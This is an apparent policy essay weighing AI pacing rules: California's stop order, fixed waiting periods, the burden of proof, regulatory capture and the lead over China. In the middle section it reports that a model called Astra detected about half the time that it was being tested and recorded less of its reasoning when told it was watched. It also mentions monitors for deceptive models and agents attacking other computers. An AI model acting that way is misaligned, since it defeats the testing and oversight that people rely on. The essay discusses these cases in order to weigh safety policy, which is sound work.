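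The state would normally let the developer respond first. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that the power would apply when a company refused to contain a system that had gone wrong. Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات* reports that developers would have to prepare procedures for shutting down training, agents and users' access. A complete shutdown would be a last resort. For example, if an agent were attacking other computers, officials might order the company to cut the agent's internet access while the model continued to answer questions.

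The least-restrictive rule puts the European Commission's proportionality requirement in a form that a court could apply, and the rescission rule ties the end of an order to the danger. Together they make it hard to turn an order into a lasting ban. The drawback is that an order is hard to issue. If a developer were about to train a model of unknown ability, officials might argue that there was a serious risk of losing control, but they would probably have no compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe. The stop order is therefore better suited to a danger that has begun to appear than to one that might arise in the next training run.

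The report also proposes rules for the period before an emergency. Companies would disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI research, and the state could limit that research if it posed a catastrophic risk. None of this is law, though the legislature could take up bills from 7 December. Even if the proposals passed, an order could do little about copies of a model already running on other people's servers.

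### When permission becomes prohibition

A law that allows training only with sufficient safeguards is in effect a ban if nobody can show that their safeguards are sufficient. Suppose the law requires a monitor to catch at least 99% of a model's attempts to deceive its users. If the tests are independent, the developer needs about 300 without a miss to be 95% confident that the monitor meets the standard, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 5%. If the law allows only one miss in 10,000, the developer needs about 30,000 tests. Running either number of tests is feasible for software. But no number of tests would satisfy a law that requires certainty that the monitor will never miss.

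The calculation also assumes that a model behaves the same way in a test as in use. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) reports that Astra detected about half the time that it was being tested, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. The testers told OpenAI that they could not determine whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. A law that put the burden of proof on developers would have prevented that release, at least until someone devised better tests.

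Such a block would have been a precaution rather than a ban, because researchers could have used Astra itself to work on the tests. It is less clear what a developer could do if the law blocked the training of Astra's successor, since tests on smaller models cannot show everything the larger one will do. Legislators could allow for this by approving a run in stages, pausing it for tests whenever perplexity or some other measure reached an agreed level.

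Rules that require permission also fail if nobody decides whether to grant it. OpenAI's thresholds could fail this way because a developer would have to wait until somebody accepted its safeguards, and the proposal does not specify who. If the companies had to agree among themselves, one could hold back a rival by refusing to accept its safeguards.

The waiting period and California's stop order have the strongest protections against both kinds of failure.

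| Question | Waiting period | California's stop order |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A large increase in a frontier model's capabilities | Compelling evidence of imminent catastrophe, or a serious risk of losing control |
| Scope | Using the new model to improve later ones | The dangerous model, including its training if necessary |
| Exit condition | 60 to 90 days, unless an agency extends the wait | The end of the imminent danger |
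| Burden of proof | On nobody during the initial wait | On the state, subject to court review |
| Search for evidence | Time for people to study the new model | An official investigation after each order |
| Lesser measure | Safety work and research with older models continue | Officials must choose the least restrictive sufficient measure |

The waiting period ends on a set date, so it could expire before anyone had learned whether the model was safe. The agency's power to extend it reduces this risk, but could also make the wait longer than necessary. Limiting each extension and requiring the agency to publish its reasons would help with both problems. A stop order has no end date, so someone must decide when the danger has passed, and this is its weak point. If the official who issued the order also makes that decision, she may fear being blamed for lifting it too early more than for lifting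 it too late. Court review offers some protection against this.

### Trump's refusal, and the charge of capture

President Trump has refused to slow down. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, quotes him as saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that he called the appeals for a slowdown a "conspiracy". If the first country to build very powerful AI gains a lasting military or economic advantage, even a delay of a few months matters, and a law that binds only American companies could cause one. Trump does not reject every safeguard. Amodei says the White House's September accord with leading AI companies advocated steps similar to embedded evaluators. But the accord is voluntary, and a federal law that slowed AI companies down would need Trump's signature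 or enough votes to override his veto.

Other opponents suspect the companies of writing rules to shut out rivals. The Blaze's *America doesn't need Dario Amodei's permission to build* (2026) argues that regulation favours big companies, because they can better afford to comply and have more say in what the shared standards require than a newcomer does. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, makes a similar accusation in the article from Freedom Bunker. He adds that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but never discusses how to align the officials who would have the power to stop it.

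Amodei would apply the law only to frontier companies, so a small firm would not have to comply until it had nearly caught up. This would protect most start-ups, but not the few that want to compete at the frontier, which are the rivals the leaders have most reason to fear. The mechanism determines how much the rules would favour the leaders. A waiting period based on advances over the best existing model would mainly burden the leader, while a rival that had only matched that model could use its new one at once. Requiring long safety cases would favour companies that already employ hundreds of safety researchers.

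Auditors could also come under the influence of the companies they audit. A METR employee told a California Senate hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies so they keep getting work. In response, the expert panel would consider letting the state assign auditors to companies, and would let it revoke the licences of auditors that lose their independence. Le Pogam's point about officials is harder to answer. Courts, published reasons and limited terms all help, but a regulator with the power to stop a dangerous training run could also stop a harmless one for political reasons.

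The Blaze also notes that OpenAI withheld the full version of its GPT-2 model in 2019, when Amodei was its research director, over fears of fake news and spam. The model now looks primitive, which is a fair reason to ask for specific evidence of danger each time. But OpenAI released the full model about nine months later, so the delay did little harm, even if it was a mistake.

### Losing ground to China

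ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese AI is about six to seven months behind American AI. The AI Futures Project estimates that the waiting period would last three and a half to five months. If only American companies slowed down for that long, they would lose between half and about five-sixths of their lead.

The calculation assumes that China's progress does not depend on America's, but ChinaTalk argues that much of it does. Chinese companies train their models on the outputs of American ones, copy proven methods, and benefit from leaks and published research. The article calls this drafting, after cyclists who save energy by riding close behind the leader. Without it, China would be about 13 to 14 months behind. If American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would have less to copy and would probably slow down too. ChinaTalk concludes that limits on computing or automated research would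 reduce the American lead but probably not eliminate it, and that longer delays before release might not reduce it at all.

These estimates are uncertain, and a follower that can no longer copy may invest more in its own research. The estimates still weaken the claim that any American law would give China the lead. They offer less support for a slowdown of several years, which would outlast even a 14-month lead. Amodei would protect the lead with stricter controls on chip exports and on China's remote use of data centres. The Chinese newspaper Global Times, as quoted by Alberto, described his September plan as an attempt to hold China back through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". The same controls might therefore make the third step, an agreement with China, harder to achieve.

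American competitors are a more immediate problem for voluntary measures. Google released four Gemini 4 frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, while OpenAI and Anthropic were describing the burden of their own precautions. A law would remove this competitive disadvantage within the United States, which is one reason companies that have slowed down are now asking for one.

### Whether pacing is too weak

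Lifland thinks Amodei's proposals would help but are far from enough. The wait would be 60 to 90 days, whereas his group wants many years because it doubts that anyone is within a year or two of knowing how to align a superintelligence with high confidence. He would make the wait longer, but the American lead over China is too short for a slowdown of many years without an international agreement.

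Representative Greg Casar, who sponsors the bill to outlaw superintelligence, objects to building it at all, as well as to the speed of development. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes his response to Amodei's essay: "we must ban AI too powerful for humans to control". A pacing law would let companies eventually build such a system if they met the conditions, while Casar's ban would not. But Amodei's rules would apply to automated research while the models doing it were still well below superintelligence. A legislator who feared both the research and its result could vote for both measures.

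A three-month wait may be long enough for researchers to discover that a new model deceives its users and correct the fault before the model is used in research. But if Lifland is right about alignment, they will not learn how to control a superintelligence in that time, and a law that ended each wait on a fixed date would let development continue anyway. An agency that extended the wait until researchers had solved that problem would be imposing a moratorium on automated research, perhaps for decades. Amodei's outline would give the agency discretion to lengthen the wait, so legislators would have to decide whether the agency could extend it for that long.
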